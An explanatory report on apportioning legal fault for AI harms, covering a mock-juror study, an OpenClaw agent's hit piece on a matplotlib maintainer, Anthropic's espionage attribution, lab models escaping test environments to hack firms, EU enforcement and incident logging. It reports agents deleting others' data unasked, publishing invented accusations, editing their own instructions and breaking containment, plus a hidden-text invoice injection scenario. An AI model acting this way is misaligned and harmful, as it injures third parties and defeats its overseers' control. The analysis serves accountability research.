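| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI tool. The AI company used it for training, and the tool later reproduced long excerpts for other people | 39.6% |
| Data loss | A restaurant owner asked an AI agent to fix a slow website. It deleted a neighbour's business data from their shared server without asking | 37.1% |
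| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice with several tools and shared the recordings. A scammer used one of them to trick her husband | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignored an AI tool's advice to see a doctor, and fasted at a friend's suggestion | 9.5% |

The AI company had contributed to the harm in the first two cases. In the kidnapping case, nobody could show that the scammer had used the AI tool's recording, and in the weight-loss case, the AI's diet plan was safe. So the mock jurors mostly blamed the AI when it had done something harmful. Thirty-six percent of them assigned the AI some fault in at least one case.

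The researchers recruited 199 American adults online to judge two cases each. They first taught the participants a simplified version of negligence law, including the rule that the harm must be foreseeable. Participants then divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the AI company and the AI system.

### Where the AI's share goes

The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the manuscript case, three participants had first given the same answer: 10 percent to the author, 40 percent to the AI company, 35 percent to the editor and 15 percent to the AI. Their second answers differed from one another. The last two columns of the table assume that the victim's fault reduces the award and that each defendant pays only its own share.

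| What the participant did with the AI's 15 percent | Author | AI company | Editor | Author's total award | Author's recovery if the editor cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave all of it to the AI company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Spread it in proportion to the other shares | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Gave more to the author and editor, and less to the company | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

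Participants had given the AI some fault in 97 usable answers. In 71 of these, or 73 percent, at least part of the AI's share moved to the victim, the user or both.

That figure includes people who, like the second participant, only scaled up the other shares. Whether this is a problem depends on how the law should treat the AI. If a company should answer for its AI as it does for an employee, the whole 15 percent belongs to the company. If the AI is more like a bankrupt defendant, it is reasonable to spread its share proportionally among the other parties, as some American courts and statutes do.

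The narrower figure leaves these people out. In 26 of 95 answers, or 27 percent, the victim or user received more than a proportional share of the AI's fault. That is about 7 percent of all the answers in the study, since most participants had given the AI no fault to reassign. Some participants may also have changed their answers simply because they reconsidered, and the study had no comparison group that answered the same question twice without learning that the AI could not bear fault.

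### Do jurors adjust their findings when they know what the victim will get?

In the final part of the study, participants learned how their percentages would determine how much was owed. Some American rules have what Nguyen and colleagues call a "liability cliff", a percentage at which the amount owed suddenly changes. Under one such rule, a victim who is 49 percent at fault for a $100,000 loss can recover $51,000, but a victim who is 50 percent at fault recovers nothing. In a few states, a victim who is even 1 percent at fault recovers nothing. Joint and several liability also has a cliff, at 1 percent under the full rule and at 51 percent under the version some states use.

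A juror who wanted to help a victim could therefore shift a percentage point or two of blame to cross the threshold. To test whether people would do this, the researchers taught two-thirds of the participants a rule with a threshold and the rest only rules without one. Everyone could see the payments change as they entered their percentages.

Under the rules with a cliff, 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold, and 9 of those 10 changes helped the victim. In the comparison group, whose participants did not know the thresholds existed, 3 of 131 answers crossed the same thresholds. None of the four rules had a clear effect by itself, but together they raised the chance of a result that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 0.3 to 7.6).

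None of the people who crossed a threshold mentioned the money in their explanations. One participant raised the AI company's fault from 10 to 51 percent, exactly enough to make it also liable for the editor's share. This participant assumed that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, which the case description did not say. Another lowered the victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent and gave almost the same reasons as before. In a real case, a judge reading the verdict would probably not notice either change.

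The study is weaker evidence about some of these rules than others. Testing whether jurors would help a victim who is only slightly at fault required participants who had given the victim a small share of the blame, and only 23 percent of the relevant answers did so.

### From mock jurors to a real trial

Unlike a real verdict, the experiment can show how much blame people would have given the AI and who received it instead. But the participants worked alone, from a one-paragraph story and a list of facts about who could have prevented the harm. A real jury hears witnesses and lawyers, argues about those facts and has to agree on an answer. The participants also all had university degrees, unlike many jurors.

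The results still suggest that jurors' rankings are more reliable than their percentages. When participants thought one party had been in a better position than another to prevent the harm, or had more of a duty to do so, they usually gave that party at least as much fault. When they judged two parties to be alike in these respects, the shares of fault they assigned were within 10 points of each other only 37 percent of the time. A 10-point difference is worth $10,000 in these cases, and much more in a case like the Orlando drone-show lawsuit.

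Mock jurors can also assign a large share of the blame to the victim. In the data-loss case, participants assigned an average of 41 percent to the business that lost its data, because it had ignored two emails recommending free backups. A jury might also assign a large share to PocketOS, whose newest backup was three months old.

The study treated the model provider and the product company as one, so it offers little evidence about how to divide fault between them. Nguyen and colleagues reason that two companies can settle their shares by contract, which is true once the victim has been fully compensated. But where each defendant pays only its own share, the division also affects the victim if one company has no money.

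Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for everyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, to protect victims when users are insolvent. They acknowledge that this would not help when the AI's share of the blame moves to the victim. In 23 of the 97 answers, it moved to the victim and none of it moved to the user. They also conclude that jurors are unlikely to find an innocent company at fault just to make it pay. The study had 199 participants, enough to rule out a very large effect of that kind but not a modest one.

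### New laws, or the ones courts already have?

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that another party was at fault.

AB 316 therefore stops a company from blaming its AI, but it does not control how jurors divide blame. A company's lawyer can still blame the user or the victim, and the mock jurors shifted fault to them without any lawyer urging it.

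Some US senators want to make liability more explicit. At a hearing on 30 September 2026 about AI agents that hack other organisations, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, said "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Liu also reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor, thinks existing laws may already provide some ways to hold companies responsible.

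By the next day, Hawley and a Democrat, Chris Murphy, had introduced a bill to make both operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The senators say liability would encourage companies to prevent such attacks, Law360 reports in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The bill may struggle to pass. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

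An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, might have helped Garcia, though the bill about hacking would not have. Hawley introduced the act with the Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue over them in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*. Under the act, Garcia would not have had to argue about whether a chatbot app was a product, but she would still have had to prove that it was defective.

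Under a 2026 Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027, courts will divide responsibility for discrimination involving an automated decision system between its developer and its deployer, according to their relative fault. The law's rule for dividing responsibility applies only to discrimination.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, suggests a broader approach based on Superfund, the American law that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic waste. Hilbert, who has given expert testimony in AI litigation, traces each company's responsibility to its decisions about what to train the model to do, which data to use, how to deploy it and how to respond to problems. One company may supply the data, another train the model, a third adapt it and a fourth sell the product. An injured person would find it very hard to prove how much each contributed, so Hilbert would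 make each company prove its own share.

Superfund is harsher than Hilbert's summary suggests. A responsible company can be liable for the entire cleanup unless it proves that the harm can reasonably be divided. Two railways proved this in *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009). They had owned 19 percent of a polluted site for 45 percent of the time it was in use, and the chemicals spilled on their land accounted for about two-thirds of the contamination. Multiplying these figures gives about 6 percent. The trial judge raised this by half to allow for error, and the Supreme Court accepted the resulting share of 9 percent.

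An AI company has no obvious equivalent of land area or years of use. It could offer test results, such as how often its model gives the same harmful answer under different system prompts, but its opponents would dispute the choice of tests. Superfund also has limits that could protect an upstream supplier. In the same case, Shell had sold some of the chemicals and knew that small amounts spilled during delivery, but the Supreme Court cleared the company because it had not intended to dispose of them.

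Herbosch argues that courts can handle harm from AI agents by adapting existing liability law. *Garcia* partly supports this argument. Without a new statute, the judge used ordinary rules about products, component makers and helpers to keep both the app company and Google in the case.

But existing law adapts only when courts decide cases, and *Garcia* ended without a decision on fault. A settlement may be the best result for a family, but if companies settle the strongest claims, judges will have few chances to explain what makes a model defective or how to divide fault between a model provider and a product company. Hilbert adds that lawsuits take years, while the products reach millions of people.

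Herbosch's proposal to make developers strictly liable for poor training data would also meet opposition. JURIST quotes John McGinnis, a law professor, who argues that strict liability could make society worse off by discouraging AI systems that do more good than harm. His argument is a good reason to be cautious about making a company pay when it wasn't careless, but a weaker objection to making it explain what it did.

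Herbosch is probably right that American law does not need new rules on who can be sued. Proof is a bigger problem, because the companies hold nearly all the records. Hilbert's proposal addresses that problem, and a court could require each company to prove its share of the blame without making it liable for the other companies' shares. In *Garcia*, Google would then have had to show how much of the model came from its own work, so Garcia would not have had to guess.

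## AI agents whose operator is unknown, or is the developer itself

Megan Garcia knew which companies to sue, but when an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh in February 2026, he did not know who was running the agent or which company's model had generated the attack.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. On GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. Willison (2026) noticed a suspicious number of crab and lobster emoji on the account's profile, which suggested that it ran on OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents on one's own computer.

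Shambaugh rejected the change because Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to stand behind each contribution, and because he had written up this task for beginners to learn from. He describes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* how the agent then looked up his past work and personal information and published a blog post about him. In the post, which was about 1,100 words long and included invented facts, the agent accused him of prejudice against AI and of protecting "his little fiefdom" out of insecurity. The agent later apologised, but it kept submitting code to other projects.

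The post persuaded some readers, and Shambaugh estimated that a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The technology site Ars Technica then covered the story using quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. It withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh saw this as accountability working properly because readers knew who had made the mistake, but nobody had yet taken responsibility for the agent.

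OpenClaw does not require its users to register, and its agents have no equivalent of a drone's Remote ID. But Shambaugh, with help from a reader, worked out from the account's public GitHub activity that the agent had been active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack 8 hours into that period. He considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

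The lack of a break for sleep is good evidence that software was doing the work. It is weaker evidence of whose idea the attack was, because the operator could have suggested it in a single message in the eighth hour and the public record would look the same.

GitHub probably had more information, such as the email address behind the account and the IP addresses used to access it, and a court could have ordered it to disclose them. Shambaugh instead invited the operator to contact him anonymously. To rule out impostors, he asked anyone who came forward to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

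### What the operator said

The operator came forward in mid-February, still anonymously, and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The statement appeared on the agent's own blog, so whoever wrote it had access to the blog, but that doesn't identify them.

Shambaugh quotes much of the statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. After that, the operator mostly sent replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and said they responded to the complaints only by telling the agent to "act more professional". One line reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". As written, this is an admission that the operator directed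 the agent's words, but the rest of the statement suggests that the word "not" is missing.

The operator also said they had switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did. Nobody has confirmed this. If it is true, a provider that received a court order might have records of the code change but not of the attack.

The providers' records could still be useful if combined. The agent had instructions to read its own files at the start of each session, so every provider whose model it used had probably received a copy of those instructions. If the providers had kept the copies, putting them in date order would show how the instructions had changed. The records would not cover sessions that used a model on the operator's own machine.

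### Ordered, invited or unprompted?

The agent's main instructions, in a file named SOUL.md, described it as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not back down when it was right. They prohibited obnoxious behaviour and leaking private information, then added that "everything else is fair game". They did not tell the agent to attack anyone, and Shambaugh found none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's safety training.

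The agent could also edit this file. The operator did not know when the lines about free speech and not backing down had appeared, so the agent may have written them itself.

That leaves three main explanations. The operator may have ordered the attack, the operator may have written instructions that invited it, or the agent may have become hostile without the operator's encouragement, perhaps after rewriting its own instructions.

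| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered by the operator | A message sent before publication that requests or approves the attack | The operator denies it, and no outsider has the message log |
| Invited by the instructions | Dated copies of SOUL.md showing that the operator wrote the combative lines; tests in which those lines make attacks more common | Some lines contain human-looking mistakes, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" |
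| Unprompted | Dated copies showing that the agent added the lines; or tests in which the same model attacks people without them | OpenClaw's standard file encourages the agent to edit it, and some lines read like AI writing |

Shambaugh puts the chance that the operator directed the attack at 20 percent, and the chance that a human was pretending to be an agent at 5 percent. The remaining 75 percent covers the other two explanations, which he does not separate. He points out that the posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them, and that their style, including the apostrophes, differs from the operator's.

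Those clues are good evidence that an AI model, not a human impostor, wrote the attack, but they do little to rule out that someone told it to, because a model told to write the post would have written it just as quickly and in the same style. When Schneier (2026) shared the story on a security blog in *Malicious AI*, a reader, Daniel Feenberg, objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. He was right, and the operator's statement did not settle the matter. The agent's comment that its operator had given it guidance only after the incident is weak evidence, like the PocketOS agent's confession, and the same comment claimed that the agent had deployed itself.

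Shambaugh thinks the answer matters less than people assume, because harassment has become easy and hard to trace either way. That is a reasonable view of the danger to the public, but the answer would matter in a lawsuit. An operator who ordered the attack is in much the same position as someone who wrote it themselves. An operator who only wrote the agent's instructions may have been careless, since an agent told to publish often, hold strong opinions and not ask before replying could predictably start a public quarrel. If the agent had rewritten mild instructions, the operator could argue that the attack was much harder to foresee.

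But some of the operator's conduct is the same under all three explanations. The operator gave the agent a public blog and, after hearing about the complaints, kept it running for six days. A court could consider whether that was careless without deciding how autonomous the agent had been. Still, American defamation law generally protects opinions, and calling Shambaugh insecure is probably an opinion, so a defamation claim would have to rely on the invented facts.

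He has not described any plan to sue. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account visible as a public record. The account then became inactive. He also found clues to the operator's location but did not publish them, because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

### How Anthropic attributed a spying campaign

A model provider can see much more when an operator does most of the work through its service. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days and banned the group's accounts as it identified them.

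In this case there was little doubt that people had ordered the attacks. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but humans chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. The full report, published in November, does not explain this attribution. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some reasons in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from 9 to 6, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

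Anthropic could see from its records which accounts had sent the requests, but it had to infer their connection to a government. Activity during office hours is weak evidence, since millions of people work those hours and a careful impostor could too. The overlap with known hackers could be much stronger evidence, but outsiders would need the technical details to judge it.

Critics wanted more of those details. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses that help others recognise the same attacker. A consultant quoted by The Stack said it lacked even an "attribution hint". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still did not know how often humans had intervened or how reliable the AI's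 work was. She wanted to see prompts, code samples and failures.

Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had agreements with it. Those organisations could look for the same traces in their own records, but the public can't tell whether they agreed with Anthropic about China.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could have used a private one. She suggested they wanted to be noticed. Her point makes the group's motive less clear but is not strong evidence that Anthropic named the wrong country.

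Anthropic's announcement also shows why it helps to have someone else check the logs. Anthropic first reported the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". The mistake does not affect the attribution, but only Anthropic had the complete record of requests.

Anthropic had conflicting interests in reporting the campaign. Its report publicised its ability to catch attackers but also disclosed that they had misused its product. The logs that identify the attackers could also show whether Anthropic should have stopped them sooner. Anthropic gives the month when it detected the campaign but not the date the campaign began. A hacked organisation could tell from its own records when the intruder got in, but it would need Anthropic's logs to learn whether Anthropic had failed to act on an earlier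 warning.

The logs are also limited to the use of Claude, as Anthropic acknowledges. If the group also used other companies' models, Anthropic may have had no record of that work. Anthropic still publishes misuse reports, and the one from September 2026 covers dozens of numbered groups, so outsiders often have to decide how far to trust a provider's attribution.

### When the developer is also the operator

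In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its models had reached the internet during tests and entered the systems of three other organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident in September.

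Each developer had trained the model and set it the task, so the developer was also the operator, and it had the logs. Nobody had to divide responsibility between a model provider, a product company and a user. Under AB 316, neither company could defend itself in a California court by arguing that its AI had caused the harm autonomously.

The affected organisations knew much less. Before OpenAI's confirmation, Hugging Face's co-founder Clément Delangue had only guessed from the attack's sophistication that a leading AI lab was behind it, The Next Web reported. Anthropic found its incidents by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Six of the runs had caused problems. The earliest incident dated from April, but the review didn't start until 23 July, so Anthropic took about three months to identify it.

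The companies deserve credit for these disclosures, which an anonymous operator would have had little reason to make. But the disclosures depended on each company being willing to examine its own logs and publish the results. Delangue asked OpenAI to release the agents' full execution traces, the step-by-step records of what they did, so that independent researchers could study them. OpenAI had not publicly agreed by the end of July.

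Hugging Face could learn from its own servers what the agents had done there, but not what instructions OpenAI had given them, how it had tried to contain them, or whether its staff had missed a warning. In Orlando, by contrast, the drones' memory cards went to a public investigator.

### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission can demand some of the missing evidence. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that providers of the most advanced models must address risks including loss of control and cyberattacks.

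OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily given documents to the AI Office. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models ran in environments they could not escape from.

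On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hacked any organisations based in the EU. Breaking the rules could cost a company up to 3 percent of its annual sales.

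Both companies may have a good defence. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that the Commission therefore has no power over the incidents, because the agents escaped during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases to the public.

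The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act describes as a trial outside the laboratory meant to gather data about how a system performs its intended purpose. An agent that accidentally escapes into another company's live systems is plainly in the real world, but its escape does not fit that description well.

The Commission's case looks stronger for any model that was already on sale at the time of the test, because the exemption covers only work done before a model's release, and providers of the most advanced models have to keep managing the models' risks afterwards. Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal research model, so the strength of the case could differ between incidents. The Commission would need the date of each test and the exact version of the model, which the developer's records should contain.

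Even a successful investigation would not compensate the hacked organisations, because any fine would go to public funds. They could not use the EU's new product liability rules, which allow only individuals to claim. They would have to sue under national law, and they might not get to see the logs the Commission had obtained, because the AI Act requires the Commission to protect companies' confidential information.

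## Records that would let an investigator divide responsibility for an AI harm

Companies rarely publish the logs of AI incidents, so researchers comparing many incidents have to work mainly from press reports. In *Whose Risks Count?* (November 2026), Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases. They could compare 1,901 of these with what a company involved had told US investors before and after the incident. Half of the 1,901 belonged to a type of risk that the company had never disclosed.

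### How often press reports identify the companies

To make that comparison, the researchers first looked for three parties in each incident: the deployer that used the system, the provider that sold it under its own name, and the upstream provider that supplied the component that failed. For FoloToy's bear, FoloToy would be the provider and OpenAI or Mistral the upstream provider.

Each party was coded as "named" if the reports named it, "described" if they pointed to a specific party without naming it (such as a regional bank), and "unknown" if they gave only a category (such as "scammers") or nothing at all. In one incident, a robot at an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon is the named deployer, but the provider is unknown because the reports did not say who made the robot.

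The paper gives no overall totals for the three labels, but in 1,706 of 3,828 incidents of deliberate misuse (45 percent), the reports named no company that had provided or deployed the system. In an older count in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, the developer was unknown for almost half of all reported incidents.

Including upstream providers added only 53 incidents to the 1,901. That figure understates their role because the comparison covered only companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It left out OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any of those companies except Alphabet.

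A reporter can usually see which product caused harm, but not which model it was running, what the system prompt contained or whether someone had approved the action. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore told their coders not to assume that the product named in the headline was the component that failed. Published accounts can misidentify the component, as two did when they attributed the replies of FoloToy's bear to the wrong model.

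Press coverage also affects which incidents enter the databases. Abraham, Chen and colleagues, in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared one of these databases with the reports California requires from companies testing self-driving cars. When they used each source to judge what phase the incidents had reached, such as growth or decline, the two agreed barely more often than by chance. Companies also disclose few incidents voluntarily. They reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their own filings.

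### What an AI flight log would contain

Suppose the forged invoice paid by the wholesaler's AI assistant contained hidden text telling the assistant to treat the new bank details as already verified. An investigator would need at least these records.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Full input to the model at each step | Whether the hidden text reached the model |
| System prompt in force that day | Whether the product company had told the assistant to check changed bank details |
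| Exact model version and settings | Whether the model had changed shortly before the payment |
| Tool calls, their results and their times | Whether the assistant looked up the supplier before paying |
| Approvals | Whether an employee had confirmed the payment, or had turned off confirmation |
| Account identity | Whose login and credentials the assistant used |

The full input includes what the user typed, along with documents, search results, earlier messages and anything the assistant had stored in memory. A log that recorded only the wholesaler's request, "pay this month's bills", would omit the hidden text and make the payment look like a simple mistake by the model.

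The model's name may not identify the exact version, because some providers let customers request the latest version under a general name. The settings matter because they determine how much randomness the model uses and which tools it can call.

No single company is likely to hold all six records. An investigator could match them more easily if the product company, the model provider and the bank all logged the same request number and kept accurate clocks. Otherwise, two similar payments made a few seconds apart could be hard to distinguish.

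Some organisations already ask for much of this. The system for improving customer-service agents described in *CARE* (2026) collects the complete run, tool results, instructions and tool definitions for each confirmed failure. It also records recent changes to the instructions and tools, which would help if an agent had worked well until recently. The report template in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has fields for the model version, the system's level of autonomy, its connections to outside tools and its interactions with other systems. The template would be a good start for a regulator, but someone without access to the logs could not complete most of it.

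### Identifiers for agents

The bank's log might show a valid login but not whether a person or an agent had used it. Railway had the same problem with the command that deleted PocketOS's database. An agent identifier would label each request with the agent that sent it, the product the agent belonged to and the account responsible for it.

A plain label is easy to fake, so the agent's supplier can add a cryptographic signature, which the receiving website checks against a public key. In 2025 OpenAI began signing the web requests that its ChatGPT agent sent. The signature shows that a request came from OpenAI's product, but not which customer was using it. The identifier could also include a code that only OpenAI could match to a customer, and a court could order OpenAI to reveal the match. The FAA can similarly match a drone's Remote ID to its owner.

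Remote ID's main weakness would remain, because someone running an agent on their own computer, as Scott Shambaugh's attacker apparently did, could leave out the identifier. Websites could refuse unidentified agents, or let them read pages but not publish. That would be practical for a bank but harder for a site such as GitHub, where many people run harmless scripts and an agent can pass for a person.

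Even a correct identifier shows only which account was used, so the investigator would still need the wholesaler's records to find out which employee had started the assistant.

### Why running the model again may give a different result

With all these records, an investigator could rerun the same model on the same input. But language models usually generate words partly at random, so the assistant might not pay the invoice the second time. Setting the randomness to zero does not fully solve this with a hosted model. Small rounding differences, which can depend on how the servers group requests, sometimes change a word, and one changed word can lead to a different action.

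The systems around the agent can also change the result. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) used a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They replaced the agent's model with a fixed procedure to rule it out as a cause of any differences between runs. They saved the environment at 24 points, restored several copies of each saved state and compared them with the original run.

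The copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases. But they behaved differently from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved files had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so every copy restarted the sequence from the beginning, while the original run had continued from partway through. When the researchers saved and restored that position as well, the copies matched the original in all 24 cases.

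So an expert who reruns an incident five times and gets the same result each time has not shown that the original incident happened that way. The reruns also need to match the original log step by step, because in this experiment the final outcomes were the same even when the steps differed.

But an investigator can learn a lot without an exact reproduction. They could compare many runs with the hidden text to many without it, as with the system prompt for FoloToy's bear. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should run this sort of test, changing only that thing and continuing from the same point.

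The same method can help separate the companies' contributions. *CARE* recommends changing the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time where feasible, and keeping the label "unknown" if the cause cannot be isolated. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that investigators should first rule out a fault in the test or the surrounding software, since a broken program can make a correct action look wrong. Both rightly allow for an unresolved result. A court may still have to decide who pays, but it can use the burden of proof to do so, without an expert guessing at a cause.

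### How quickly the evidence disappears

A test like this requires the original input and the original model, and both may be gone by the time anyone investigates. In 2025 OpenAI's standard terms for developers allowed it to keep prompts and replies for up to 30 days to check for misuse. Approved customers could arrange zero retention, under which OpenAI stored neither. Anthropic offered similar arrangements, but could keep content for up to two years if it had flagged that content as breaking its usage policy. Providers revise these terms and large customers negotiate their own, so an investigator has to find the terms that applied on the day of the harm.

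Thirty days is short compared with the time a lawsuit takes. In the Orlando drone case, the family sued more than seven months after the crash. A lawyer can demand that a company preserve its records before suing, but must first identify the company. The parents of a child hurt by a talking toy might spend those 30 days finding out which company's model the toy used.

A court can also order a company to stop deleting data. In May 2025, the court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. Such an order cannot recover conversations the company has already deleted or never stored.

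When a model provider has zero retention, the product company may still keep its own log. But the investigator then has only that log, held by a company that may be at fault, and no provider record to compare it with.

Model providers also withdraw old models, often within a year or two. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. A court could therefore order a test on a withdrawn Anthropic model. The test would be fair only if Anthropic had also kept the settings and safety filters it used at the time of the harm.

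### Can software find the step that went wrong?

If the log survives, an investigator still has to work out from it what went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could do this. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed tasks from 127 systems of several AI agents working together. For each failure, a model has to name the responsible agent and the "decisive error", the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed.

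The best method for identifying the agent responsible for a failure was right 53.5 percent of the time, and the best for identifying the step where the error occurred was right only 14.2 percent of the time. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first answers, so the benchmark's correct answers depend partly on judgement.

Results have improved considerably since then. In August 2026, *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* reported 72.3 percent accuracy for the agent and 50.0 percent for the step. In October, Liao, Zhai and colleagues, in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, found the right step in 50 percent of the logs from Who&When's automatically generated systems, but in only 32.8 percent of those from its hand-built system, which are much longer on average.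 Their method worked without the correct answers to the tasks, which an investigator often wouldn't have. It ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a newer model might do better.

In November, Luo, Ling and Fang (*CoLFA*, 2026) found the step more often than any of the ten methods they compared theirs with in their main tests, partly by tracing how agents had passed work to one another. But they gave the model the correct task answers on Who&When, so their results are not directly comparable with the October ones.

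Newer models also have trouble with this task. In *Fine-MFA* (November 2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images as well as text, the best configuration, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 75.7 out of 100 for supporting its explanations with evidence but 39.3 for finding the original error. An explanation can therefore be supported by real log entries and still identify the wrong step, which would be a serious problem in court.

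These tools can already help an investigator decide which parts of a long log to read first. They are much weaker as proof, because most only read the log and never test whether correcting a step would have changed the result. Who&When Pro, a later benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, is an exception. Its creators replayed the first part of each run and inserted one error themselves, so they knew where the fault began.

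Identifying the agent that made the decisive error also may not establish which company was responsible. PocketOS had one coding agent, but four companies could have prevented the deletion, so an investigator who found the error would still have to divide responsibility among them.

### Dividing responsibility with a tensor

In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (May 2026), Hu, Huang and colleagues proposed a way to divide responsibility for an AI harm. They use "provenance" to mean records that connect each part of a system, and the company behind it, to the outcome.

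They begin with causal contribution, which is the probability of the harm in the actual run minus its probability in a similar run without a particular party's relevant decisions. Suppose the assistant had a 90 percent chance of paying the forged invoice. Either a check on bank details added by the product company or payment approvals left on by the wholesaler would alone have lowered that chance to 10 percent, so each party's contribution is 0.8.

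Those figures add up to 1.6 because either precaution would have been enough. The method therefore scales the contributions so that the shares add up to 1. It also gives a party no share if it could not reasonably have foreseen the harm. Any responsibility left over goes to institutions, such as regulators or standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but did not.

The responsibility tensor is a table with a number from 0 to 1 for each party, each harm and each dimension of responsibility. Hu and colleagues discuss eight dimensions, including law, ethics and technical standards. To get one party's total share of a harm, they multiply its number in each dimension by the weight of that dimension and add the results:

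share = (weight 1 × number 1) + (weight 2 × number 2) + ...

The weights must add up to 1.

The forged invoice example has one harm, three parties and two dimensions. "Standards" covers whether a party built adequate technical checks, and "professionalism" covers whether it left a decision to the AI that a person should have made. The example uses invented numbers and assumes that no responsibility is left over for institutions.

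| Party | Standards | Professionalism | Share if standards have a weight of 0.8 | Share if standards have a weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
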